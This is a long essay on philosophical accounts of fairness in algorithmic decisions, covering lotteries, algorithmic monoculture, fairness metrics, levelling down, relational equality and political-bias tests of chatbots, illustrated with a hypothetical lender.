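Broome also favoured lotteries when claims are unequal, with each person's chance weighted by the strength of their claim. He found it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance. Brad Hooker objected with a case in which one person needs a medicine to stay alive and another needs it to save a finger. Hooker thought it would be very unfair if the second person won the weighted lottery. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) adds that Broome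 gave no real argument for weighted lotteries, and that fairness may just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. The case for lotteries is therefore much stronger when claims are equal.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Rejected applicants often complain that a decision was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman distinguish three meanings of "arbitrary" and argue that an isolated arbitrary decision, such as a hiring manager's choice to interview only candidates with purple shoelaces, generally wrongs nobody.

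"Arbitrary" may mean unpredictable. People need some predictability to plan their lives, but Creel and Hellman think an applicant is entitled to a predictable decision only in special circumstances, such as when an employer has advertised the qualifications it wants and she has relied on the advertisement. In that case, her complaint is about something like a broken promise.

An applicant who calls a lender's decision arbitrary may mean that no rules constrained it. An algorithm is a set of rules, so this complaint rarely fits one unless she means that nobody can understand the rules. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations are valuable for other reasons. They help expose forbidden motives, show applicants what to improve and let them correct mistakes, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened. Philosophers who believe in a right to justification would say that the lender owes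 her an explanation even when it serves none of these purposes.

In the third sense, an arbitrary decision is an unreasonable one, which raises the question of whose interests the reason must serve. Creel and Hellman doubt that a lender must decide for the good of the public or the applicant. If it had such a duty, the wrong would be the breach of that duty, not the arbitrariness of the decision. That leaves the lender's own interests, but then the applicant is objecting that the lender pursues its profit inefficiently, and it is hard to see why it owes her efficiency.

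This argument is persuasive for a private firm with many competitors, but less so for a welfare office, which does have a duty to act for public reasons. Creel and Hellman themselves treat criminal justice as an exception.

### When every firm uses the same system

If one manager rejects an applicant because of their shoelaces, the applicant can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman think the more serious wrong occurs when the same people are rejected everywhere. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a hiring tool's training data all happened to be bad employees. The tool may learn to reject Williams graduates, and if most employers buy it, those graduates lose access to much of the job market. Separate tools trained on the same data may have the same effect.

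On this view, arbitrariness matters only indirectly, because shutting someone out of most jobs or loans needs a justification and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not justify the exclusion, since its only merit is that it helps firms reach their own goals. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adds that arbitrary errors can fall more heavily on minority groups, and that the harm compounds when one model dominates a sector.

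*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real hiring. It analyses about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games run by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models then recommended them or not. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the paper reanalyses an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and finds that the rate of rejection everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce.

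The contrast is only suggestive, because the earlier experimenters had designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant passed at least 52. Total exclusion therefore depended on where people applied as well as how the models scored them. Still, an applicant would need to submit about 25 applications to get the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

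Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If firms hire in turn from one shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people are left jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm, though they may be different people.

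Their reply works less well for loans, because the number of loans is not fixed in the same way. If ten lenders all use the lender's score, the 160 would-be repayers it refuses in group B are refused by all ten. If the ten used equally accurate scores with independent errors, each would-be repayer in group B would have a 50% chance with each lender, and the chance of being refused by all ten would be about one in a thousand. But about 45% of would-be defaulters in group B would also find a lender, instead of 6%, so lenders would face more defaults.

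### Putting lotteries to the test

Creel and Hellman's main remedy is to add randomness. Several models are often about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. One may overlook Alice and another Juan. If each firm picks one of these models at random for each decision, neither Alice nor Juan faces the same mistake at every firm.

Jain and colleagues develop this into a general proposal for scarce goods. They argue that a lottery respects the claims of people who lose, and that predictions are too uncertain for small differences in score to be decisive. To meet Hooker's objection, they suggest a partial lottery. The decision-maker gives some places to the people with the strongest claims, turns away those with the weakest, and holds a weighted lottery among people near the cut-off. This is a compromise with Broome's principle, because people with the weakest claims still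 get no chance.

Jain and colleagues tested the idea of allocating some places by lottery, using Swiss unemployment records from 2003 for 78,294 people who had received no assistance. The hypothetical task was to give job-search support to the quarter of them most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Overall, 44% stayed out of work that long, compared with about 63% of those the models ranked in the top quarter. When the researchers awarded half of the places by lottery to people near the cut-off, the share among those selected fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

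A second method did better still. They retrained a model 11 times on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone selected by all the versions, and held a lottery for the remaining places among those selected by only some. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery, with a loss of 0.2 points. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20%, with a loss of about 2% in selection quality.

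Lotteries sacrificed little in the Swiss test because people near the cut-off had similar prospects. The lender's applicants have different prospects, so moving 100 loans from the high band to the low band by lot would lead to about 60 more defaults. A lottery within the high band would add no defaults. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts should judge each defendant on the facts, not in competition with others.

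### Who chooses the criteria

Someone must also decide which information a procedure may use. In 2018 Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed asking the public. Their respondents judge whether it is fair to use each feature, first without further information, then supposing it makes predictions more accurate, and then supposing it widens disparities between groups. A model's process fairness is the share of respondents who accept every feature it uses. If 90% accept the use of income but only 50% accept the use of postcodes, a model that uses both can score no higher than 50%. The developer can look for the most accurate model above a chosen level of approval.

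This turns a vague demand for relevant information into a number. But respondents judge features by name, and may approve of one without realising how much it reveals about ethnicity. The score also covers only the inputs, so a lender could use acceptable features and still give applicants no chance to correct their data.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view of procedure. It studies Kiva, a nonprofit lender whose website lets members of the public fund small loans to borrowers around the world, usually $25 at a time. A recommender system affects which borrowers they see. In three workshops, nine Kiva employees from five departments worked through two scenarios, search results for a new lender and personalised emails to an existing one. They chose the three factors that mattered most for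 fairness and discussed who would gain or lose from each.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the answers using organisational justice, a theory from workplace research. It distinguishes between fairness in outcomes (distributive justice), in the decision process (procedural justice) and in how people are treated and portrayed (interactional justice). One concern about interactional justice was that a large photograph of a smiling face attracts money for reasons unrelated to the loan.

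The main procedural disagreement was over how far Kiva should steer its lenders. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another feared "playing God" and wanted lenders to decide which loans deserved support. Personalised recommendations caused a similar conflict. They can trap lenders in an "echo chamber", but they may also keep lenders on the site, which helps borrowers.

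Each workshop agreed on three indicators to monitor. The most popular were lender conversion, meaning the number of lenders who become repeat users, and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. Nobody could say how to combine the indicators into one judgement, or how improving one would affect the others. No borrowers or lenders took part, so the study shows how staff understand fairness. Much of what staff said about procedure concerned lenders' freedom, whereas borrowers might care more about the photographs or about getting a turn at the top of the page.

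### Political even-handedness in language models

Impartiality also matters when a system allocates nothing. People ask chatbots about abortion, taxes and immigration, and developers say they want the answers to be fair to each side. Two companies published tests of this in 2025.

The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies "treat like cases alike" almost literally. It sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A second model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All these models are now more than a year old.

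OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that compares each answer with a standard of objectivity. The test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this figure is low partly because few conversations are political.

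The two tests can give different results. A model that eagerly amplified the views of every user, left or right, would do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. Each company used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and they agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Graders that agree could still share a bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two model graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

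Newer studies show that findings of political bias depend heavily on how it is measured. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models mostly landed near the middle. GPT was especially neutral, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The Washington Post, however, found that ChatGPT took positions associated with the left in 80% of its answers, according to Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026). The two studies used different tasks, and the middle of Swedish politics may be left of the American middle.

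Measured political bias also depends on how a model is tested. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) placed eight models on a political map under 300 test configurations, and the phrasing of instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found that models express stronger and broader values in extended role-play than in reply to direct questions, so tests with one question and one answer may miss some bias. Models can also treat countries unequally. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, one Qwen model rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs.

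Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, use another definition, by which a model is fair if it assigns equal probability to the texts of all parties. The ten models they tested assigned lower probability to texts by far-right and nationalist parties than to those by social democrats. It is unclear why this is unfair in itself, since a party's texts may be improbable only because its style is unusual. But they also found that the measure correlates with translation quality, so some parties' supporters may get worse translations.

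### Whose norms count as impartial

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young challenged the ideal behind all these procedures, arguing that supposedly impartial standards tend to carry the norms of a dominant group. For example, employers who rank candidates by merit usually also judge their temperament and manners, and people learn the preferred ones in some social settings more than in others. Applying such a standard to everyone, even while ignoring race and sex, leaves the dominant group's advantage in place and makes it look like merit.

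Young's argument applies to the lender. If its score rewards long, unbroken employment, people who have stopped work to care for relatives get lower scores. If it counts bank loans but not contributions to a neighbourhood savings club, it overlooks one way people show they are reliable. Either could help explain why only 200 members of group B are in the high band, though the counts alone are not enough to establish this. Designers of political tests face the same difficulty, because they must decide which views form a pair and which words are neutral.

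The objection is stronger against the choice of criteria, which Hart said the maxim leaves open, than against applying the chosen criteria consistently. Utilitarians, egalitarians and believers in merit would score applicants differently, but none wants a loan officer to approve friends without scrutiny or invent extra requirements for strangers. A lender that accepted Young's argument might start to count savings-club contributions, but its staff would still need to count them the same way for a stranger as for a cousin.

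## Fairness as just distribution: equality, equity and priority

On the distributive reading, a system is fair only if the benefits and burdens it produces are justly shared. The lender could treat every applicant's savings-club contributions alike and still make 600 loans to group A and 200 to group B. On this reading, the impartial procedure would not be enough to justify that division.

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, helps explain why people who study algorithms turn to the distributive reading. Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity or contempt, but software has neither, although its developers might. Others think it is wrong because it judges people by generalisations about their group. But every statistical prediction relies on such generalisations, and so does an employer who uses test scores to predict performance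 at work. Binns therefore looks to egalitarianism, the idea that people are fundamentally equal and that some inequalities need correcting. He concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns.

Equal moral worth need not mean equal shares. According to Kuppler and colleagues, all contemporary theories of distributive justice accept that people have equal worth, but they disagree about what equal treatment this requires.

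### What the theories ask of the lender

Strict equality requires everyone to have the same amount of whatever matters. Its defenders argue that members of a society owe one another reasons that all of them could accept, so anyone who claims a larger share must justify it. Suppose the lender's 800 loans are worth £10,000 each. Dividing the money equally among all 2,000 applicants would give each £4,000. If each applicant needed £10,000 to buy a van for work, none of them could buy one with their share.

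*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) discusses a case that draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Instead of equality, Frankfurt proposed sufficiency, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. A lender that accepted this view would look for applicants whose lack of credit keeps them below a decent minimum, and would not care whether millionaires borrow more than people who are merely comfortable. Critics reply that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that the smallest gain to someone below it would outweigh the largest gain to someone above it.

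The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a repaid loan would do the same amount of good for a high-band applicant with savings as for a poor applicant in the low band. If defaults do borrowers no harm, the expected benefit is four times as large for the high-band applicant, who has an 80% chance of repaying, compared with 20% for the poorer one. The lender should choose the poorer applicant only if benefits to her matter more than four times as much. A supporter of this view could therefore accept a lender that mostly serves the high band, but would want it to choose the poorer of two applicants within that band. One objection is that enough small gains to comfortable people can still outweigh a large gain to one person in desperate need.

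Luck egalitarians, unlike proponents of these theories, consider how people came to be badly off. They use Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the result of a gamble that someone could have foreseen and declined. Brute luck is the result of circumstances that people could not reasonably avoid, such as the family they were born into. Luck egalitarians want to correct only inequalities that come from brute luck. An applicant whose score reflects a childhood in poverty would have a claim to help, but one whose score fell because he lost his savings at a casino would not.

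Many cases are harder to classify. A parent who gives up work to care for a child takes a foreseeable risk with her future earnings, yet some luck egalitarians would compensate her because childcare benefits society. Critics also think the theory is too harsh on people who cause their own misfortune, and Elizabeth Anderson argues that it demeans those it compensates. Applying the theory to groups A and B would require knowing why fewer members of group B are in the high band.

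Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that anyone may apply and that the best qualified succeed. The lender meets the formal standard if it scores everyone on relevant qualifications. The fair standard also covers the schools and jobs that shaped those qualifications, most of which are outside the lender's control.

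Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged. A strict lending cut-off could pass this test if it kept interest rates low enough for poor people to borrow, but it would fail if a more generous policy served them better. Hertweck and colleagues point out that applying such a principle requires comparing a distribution with the feasible alternatives. Rawls also gave fair equality of opportunity precedence over the difference principle, so cheaper credit for the poorest would not justify a system in which birth determines people's opportunities.

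### Two meanings of equity

In current policy usage, equality means the same share for everyone, and equity means shares adjusted to need or circumstance. A city aims at equality if it gives every school the same budget per pupil, and at equity if it gives more per pupil to schools with many poor pupils.

Psychologists have long used the word in almost the opposite sense. In the theory that J. Stacy Adams developed in the 1960s, an exchange is equitable when rewards are in proportion to contributions:

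(person 1's reward) / (person 1's contribution) = (person 2's reward) / (person 2's contribution).

If one worker earns £800 for 40 hours and another earns £400 for 20 hours of the same work, their pay is equitable in this sense, even if the second worker has three children to support and the first has none. In 1975 Morton Deutsch argued that equity is only one of several principles of justice, alongside equality and need. He expected equity to dominate where people mainly want to be productive, equality where they want good relations, and need where they care most about each other's welfare. Policymakers now use "equity" for something close to what Deutsch called need.

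Adams's sense is closer to desert, the idea that people should get what they deserve. Kuppler and colleagues list contribution, effort and sacrifice as common grounds for deserving a share of what people produce together. If a regulator told the lender to make credit more equitable, the lender could reward applicants with long repayment records or offer easier terms to people who have never been able to build one. If group B has had less access to credit, the first policy would favour group A and the second would favour group B.

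### What each metric assumes about desert

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) shows that several statistical fairness metrics follow from equality of opportunity if one adds an assumption about what people deserve. It uses an economic model that divides the influences on people's lives into circumstances and effort. "Effort" covers everything for which society may hold a person accountable, which could include talent. Opportunity is equal if people who make the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. The framework lets society decide which features belong in each category.

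To apply the model to predictions, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what she receives minus what she deserves for her effort. Prediction errors give some people more than they deserve and others less. Fairness requires equally deserving people to have the same chances of gaining or losing from these errors.

Suppose people who would repay deserve a loan and people who would default do not. Let a loan count as 1 and no loan as 0. A would-be repayer then has an advantage of 0 if she gets a loan and −1 if she is refused. Her chance of refusal is 14.3% in group A and 50% in group B. A would-be defaulter has an advantage of 1 if he gets a loan, and his chance of getting one is 27.3% in group A and 5.9% in group B. Under these assumptions, equal opportunity requires both gaps to disappear, which is the same as requiring equalised odds, but other assumptions lead to other metrics.

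| Metric | What people deserve | What people receive | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Fails: approves 60% and 20% |
| Equalised odds | What their actual outcome merits | The decision | Fails: error rates differ |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | A correct or mistaken prediction | Passes: 80% correct in both groups |
| Predictive parity | What the system predicts | The actual outcome | Passes: 80% of borrowers repay in both groups |

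Equal accuracy ignores whether an error helps or harms the person concerned, a weakness Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. The lender makes 200 mistakes in each group. In group A, 80 of them are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with 160 in group B. The rest are loans to people who default.

Predictive parity needs the strangest assumption, that people deserve whatever the system predicts for them. Heidari and colleagues defend it with the example of drink-driving. The law gives the same punishment to drunk drivers who take the same risk, whether or not they crash, because crashing is largely a matter of luck. They also imagine an online course where software uses students' study habits to predict whether they will pass an oral exam. Students choose how to study, so it seems reasonable to hold them accountable for the prediction. The same defence works for the lender only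 as far as applicants control the features behind their scores, and a low-band applicant may not have chosen her postcode or employment history.

This derivation relies on a luck egalitarian account from the economist John Roemer, who measured effort by a person's rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. Alice and Ben each rank first in their group, so they have the same prospects under Roemer's account, and Alice may get a better job than Bob even though they have the same amount of education.

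Heidari and colleagues treat the two possible predictions as two ranks, but this does not fit the lender's case, because a middle-ranked member of group A is in the high band while a middle-ranked member of group B is in the low band. Lending to the top 400 in each group, for example, would treat people of the same rank alike. This is demographic parity. The lender would still make 800 loans, but defaults would rise from 160 to about 280.

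The framework also offers a response to the impossibility results. Equalised odds assumes that people are accountable for what they actually do, while predictive parity assumes that they are accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues think that at most one of these assumptions is usually acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to demand both metrics. This helps someone who has already decided what borrowers deserve, but two people who disagree about that will still choose different metrics.

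### Why metrics and theories fit loosely

Kuppler and colleagues also connect most error metrics with equality of opportunity, but they think the principle is a poor guide to distributing errors. Although people may deserve or need different amounts of credit, nobody deserves a higher risk of a mistaken decision. Equalised odds makes error rates equal between groups but allows a higher error rate for would-be repayers than for would-be defaulters. Kuppler and colleagues would give every individual the same chance of a correct decision, whatever their ethnicity, education or eventual outcome. The lender falls well short of this, deciding correctly for 94% of would-be defaulters in group B but only 50% of would-be repayers.

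The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone also argue that when a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, this may be an injustice and a reason to criticise the model itself, however its predictions are used. Scantamburlo and colleagues would reject this view. Applying it also requires deciding how to measure performance, because the lender's score is equally accurate for both groups overall but identifies a much smaller share of group B's reliable borrowers than of group A's.

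Kuppler and colleagues link demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, because it treats group differences in outcomes as bad luck that should not affect decisions. Demographic parity makes some sense when an agency rewards merit, but it can backfire when the agency offers help. If employers discriminate against women, female jobseekers will stay unemployed longer and need more training places. A model that had to predict the same unemployment rate for women and men would hide that need. Kuppler and colleagues therefore want the model to describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and the decision rule to correct them. Their solution depends on accurate records and on a decision-maker who wants to make the correction, as a public employment agency may, though a commercial lender has less reason to.

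Hertweck and colleagues offer another explanation for why fairness metrics match theories of justice only loosely. Most of these theories concern what individuals should have, while the metrics compare groups. No real system achieves its ideal distribution, so on their account the metrics measure whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others.

An auditor would need to check both the overall distribution and who gets less than they deserve. A bank clerk who decides every loan by coin toss gives the groups equal approval rates but treats equally creditworthy people differently. A teacher who gives Cs to a small minority whose work deserves Bs barely changes the overall spread of grades, but her bias harms only that minority.

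The right metric depends on the chosen theory. For sufficiency, Hertweck and colleagues compare the share of each group that has enough, because averages can mislead. Suppose people need 10 units. If 95% of one group have 10.2 and the rest have 5, the average is 9.94. If 95% of another group have 9.8 and the rest have 15, the average is 10.06. Only the second group's average meets the threshold, although 95% of its members fall short. For a theory that gives priority to the worst-off individuals, they suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group.

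### Levelling down

The lender could equalise true positive rates without making any extra loans. Suppose it draws lots among group A's 600 high-band applicants and lends to only 350 of them. About 280 will repay, which is 50% of group A's 560 would-be repayers and matches group B's rate. In group A, 200 people who would have repaid lose their loans, and group B gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

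If the lender had to equalise these rates, levelling down would be the cheapest way to do it. Suppose a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. Cutting group A's loans would lose 200 repayments and avoid 50 defaults, for a net cost equal to the earnings on 150 repaid loans. Raising group B's true positive rate to 85.7% would require about 571 loans to its low band. About 114 of those borrowers would repay and 457 would default, for a net cost equal to the earnings on about 343 repaid loans.

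*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises parity constraints because many of them level down in practice. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other. However, in the paper's tests of standard fairness software, the worse-off group usually gained something too. The lottery is therefore an extreme case. The randomised method for equalising both of the lender's error rates is more typical, since good borrowers in group B gained from it, though far less than those in group A lost.

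Parfit raised a philosophical objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in at least one respect, even if it benefits nobody. In a world where some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be in one way good. Many people find this impossible to believe. The priority view avoids the problem because it gives a strong reason to help blind people and no reason to harm anyone else. It also suggests a different problem with the lender, which is that 160 reliable people in group B cannot borrow. Taking loans away from group A does not help them.

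Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several. Hertweck and colleagues cite G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who hold that equality best describes what justice is before any compromise with other values, even when it requires levelling down. On this view, the lender's lottery makes things more just in one respect but may still be a bad policy. Temkin also rejected the objection's assumption that nothing can be bad in any respect unless it is bad for someone. If cruel people end up happier than kind ones, many of us think something is wrong, even though making the cruel people less happy would benefit nobody.

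Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from unjust treatment. Parfit distinguished this position from the one he was attacking. These egalitarians need not think that blinding anyone would be an improvement. If the lender had been favouring group A, they could demand that it stop, even if the result was fewer loans overall. But the lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, so these egalitarians would first have to show that using a single cut-off was unjust.

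Levelling down may also have hidden benefits. If members of both groups bid for the same houses, fewer loans for group A could lower prices for group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, but they think developers rarely collect the evidence needed to show that it is.

They propose "levelling up" instead, which sets a minimum rate that a system must reach for every group. If the minimum true positive rate were 60%, the lender could leave group A alone and make about 160 loans to group B's low band, of which about 32 would be repaid and 128 would default. Hertweck and colleagues observe that such a minimum resembles a sufficiency standard for groups, and it has the same difficulty with thresholds. If the minimum were 50%, the lender would already comply.

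### Equality of what?

Those 128 borrowers probably would not benefit from loans they could not repay. In 1979 the economist Amartya Sen asked egalitarians "equality of what?" The same question applies to fairness metrics, which mostly measure how decisions are distributed, although people care about how those decisions affect their lives.

Binns notes that researchers usually assume a decision such as an approved loan is good for the person who receives it. Egalitarians disagree about what makes such a decision valuable. Some focus on welfare, meaning pleasure or satisfied preferences, and others on resources such as income and assets. Sen focused on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do. A £10,000 loan may buy one applicant a van, while another, who uses a wheelchair, needs £20,000 for a van she can drive. Lending each of them £10,000 would give them equal resources but unequal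 capabilities.

The same decision can help one person and harm another. In a medical example from Heidari and colleagues, an invasive examination benefits patients who have the suspected disease and harms those who don't. A loan can also harm a borrower who defaults, because the default can damage her credit record or make her lose her home. Only 20% of group B's low band would repay, so lending to that band helps its members on average only if the harm from a default is less than a quarter of the benefit from a repaid loan. If the harm is greater than that, the 160 extra loans would satisfy the 60% minimum but leave group B worse off.

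Heidari and colleagues demonstrated the problem with data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities. They assumed that a prediction of low crime benefits a community, especially one where most residents are not white. One method nearly equalised how far predictions were too high or too low in the two kinds of community, but it left the worse-off group with low average welfare. Another maximised that group's average welfare but produced larger differences in error. They invented the welfare formulas for the demonstration, so it shows that equal errors can conflict with people's welfare, but not how often they do.

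Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the groups' welfare instead of the decisions they receive. Welfare is closer to what people care about, but much harder to measure. A lender can see whether a borrower repays, but not how the loan affected the borrower's family. Measures that are easier to obtain can be misleading, as when an American health algorithm used past spending as a proxy for illness.

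Even a perfect measure of welfare would not satisfy everyone. In *Beyond bias and discrimination*, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) argue that the debate over healthcare algorithms has treated fairness only as distribution, when it also concerns respect and the relations between people. For example, a hospital could give two patients equally good care but treat only one of them with respect.

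## Fairness as equal standing between people

Suppose a doctor asks one patient what he wants but discusses another with a nurse as if she were not in the room. Both get equally good care, so she has no complaint about her share of it. On the socio-relational reading, the hospital has still treated her unfairly, because fairness concerns whether people stand as equals to one another. Philosophers call this ideal relational equality. Its defenders look for hierarchy, domination and disrespect, which can persist even when everyone has the same amount of care, money or credit.

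### What egalitarian movements want

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, complained that philosophers were so absorbed in compensating people for bad luck that they had lost touch with actual egalitarian movements. Gay and lesbian campaigners wanted to marry and to appear in public without shame or fear of violence. Disabled people objected to inaccessible public spaces and to being stereotyped as incompetent. More money alone could not have met these demands.

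Anderson's negative aim for equality is to end oppression, meaning relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, marginalise, demean or use violence against others. Her positive aim is a community of equals, in which each member accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the others could accept, and nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. She needed both because a successful woman whose firm never promotes women to the top may escape oppression without having equal standing.

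Distribution still matters on this view, because shares of goods can help to secure equal relations, result from them or be part of them. Anderson thought everyone should have lifelong access to what they need to live, take part in the economy and act as citizens. Society does not owe anyone card lessons, because being bad at cards does not make a person socially inferior. Exclusion from credit threatens people's standing when they need a loan to buy the car that gets them to work, but not when they want one for a holiday home.

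How a benefit is given matters too. Anderson imagined a state agency that sends unlucky citizens cheques, with letters explaining that other people find them repulsive or place little value on their talents. Even if the amounts were right, the letters would be insulting. A lender would make a similar mistake if it offered group B cheaper loans on condition that each applicant sign a statement that she cannot manage money.

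The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explained the ideal through personal relationships. A couple who want to live as equals must each give the other's interests as much weight as their own when they make decisions together. Dividing their possessions in half is not enough. This ideal extends more easily to a public agency, which is supposed to serve everyone, than to a commercial lender, whose customers expect it to look after its own interests.

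### Oppression without an oppressor

Anderson drew on Iris Marion Young's five forms of oppression. In exploitation, one group benefits from another's work. Marginalisation excludes people from useful participation in society. Powerlessness means taking orders and rarely giving them. Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group treats its own experience as the norm and marks everyone else as different. The fifth form is violence that people have reason to fear simply because they belong to a group.

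According to the survey article *Structural injustice*, Young popularised the term "structural injustice" in the 2000s. Her main example was Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. She needs a car to get to work, and after buying one she can't afford the deposit on a flat. She and her children face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with followed the normal rules. The injustice is that the acceptable actions of many people combine to leave people in her position so vulnerable. Members of group B may end up in the low band in a similar way, without anyone intending to harm them.

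*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses Anderson's theory to explain when a ranking threatens people's standing. A ranking need not do so by itself, but it becomes dangerous when a whole sector uses the same one, because repeated exclusion from jobs, education or credit may lead others to look down on the people at the bottom, or leave them in other people's power.

### Demeaning acts and missing reasons

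Deborah Hellman's 2008 account of discrimination explains how a single act can lower someone's standing. For Hellman, an act demeans people when it expresses that they are of lesser worth and comes from someone with the power to put them down. What it expresses depends on history and social context. A head teacher who seats Black and white pupils on opposite sides of a hall demeans the Black pupils, even if the seats are equally good and she means no harm, whereas dividing pupils by surname demeans nobody. Similarly, a lender's use of postcodes might demean residents of a district that banks once refused to serve, but not those of another district with the same average score.

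The German philosopher Rainer Forst holds that everyone has a right to justification, so that no relations should exist "that cannot be adequately justified towards those involved". He also sees this as a question of power, of who decides what. Explaining a decision is not always enough to justify it. A lender that tells an applicant her postcode lowered her score has explained its refusal, but to justify it, the lender must also give her an acceptable reason for counting postcodes at all.

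### Respect for persons and for particular individuals

Giovanola and Tiribelli combine these ideas in an account of fairness for healthcare algorithms. They object that the technical literature usually equates fairness with non-discrimination, and argue that discrimination is wrong because it denies people recognition respect, which everyone deserves as a human being. This is different from admiring someone's character or achievements, so a bank can judge an applicant's record to be poor and still show her recognition respect.

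Discrimination therefore does damage in two dimensions. In the socio-relational dimension, people stop recognising one another as equals. In the distributive dimension, the belief that some people count for less makes it easier to give them less. Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that fairness has the same two dimensions. For distribution they adopt Rawls's fair equality of opportunity and difference principle, and for social relations Forst's right to justification. In another paper, *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), they list "fair equality of relationship" instead of the difference principle, so the exact components are not settled.

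They then argue that people deserve equal respect for their humanity and also respect as particular individuals with their own commitments, relationships and projects. These two kinds of respect can conflict. Respecting people's humanity may mean not prying into their strengths and weaknesses, while respecting them as individuals requires knowing something about them.

Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of an elderly patient who must apply online for a health programme and may or may not need help. A system that ignores her age could leave her without care, but one that assumes all old people are vulnerable could insult her. They propose that the system tell patients how it has classified them and why, let them help correct the profile, and offer extra support mainly to those who ask for it.

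Fairness, on Giovanola and Tiribelli's account, requires more than non-discrimination. Suppose the lender refused all 1,200 low-band applicants without giving reasons or allowing appeals. Withholding reasons and appeals would not itself be discriminatory, since both groups would be treated the same way. On this account, the lender would still wrong all 1,200 people.

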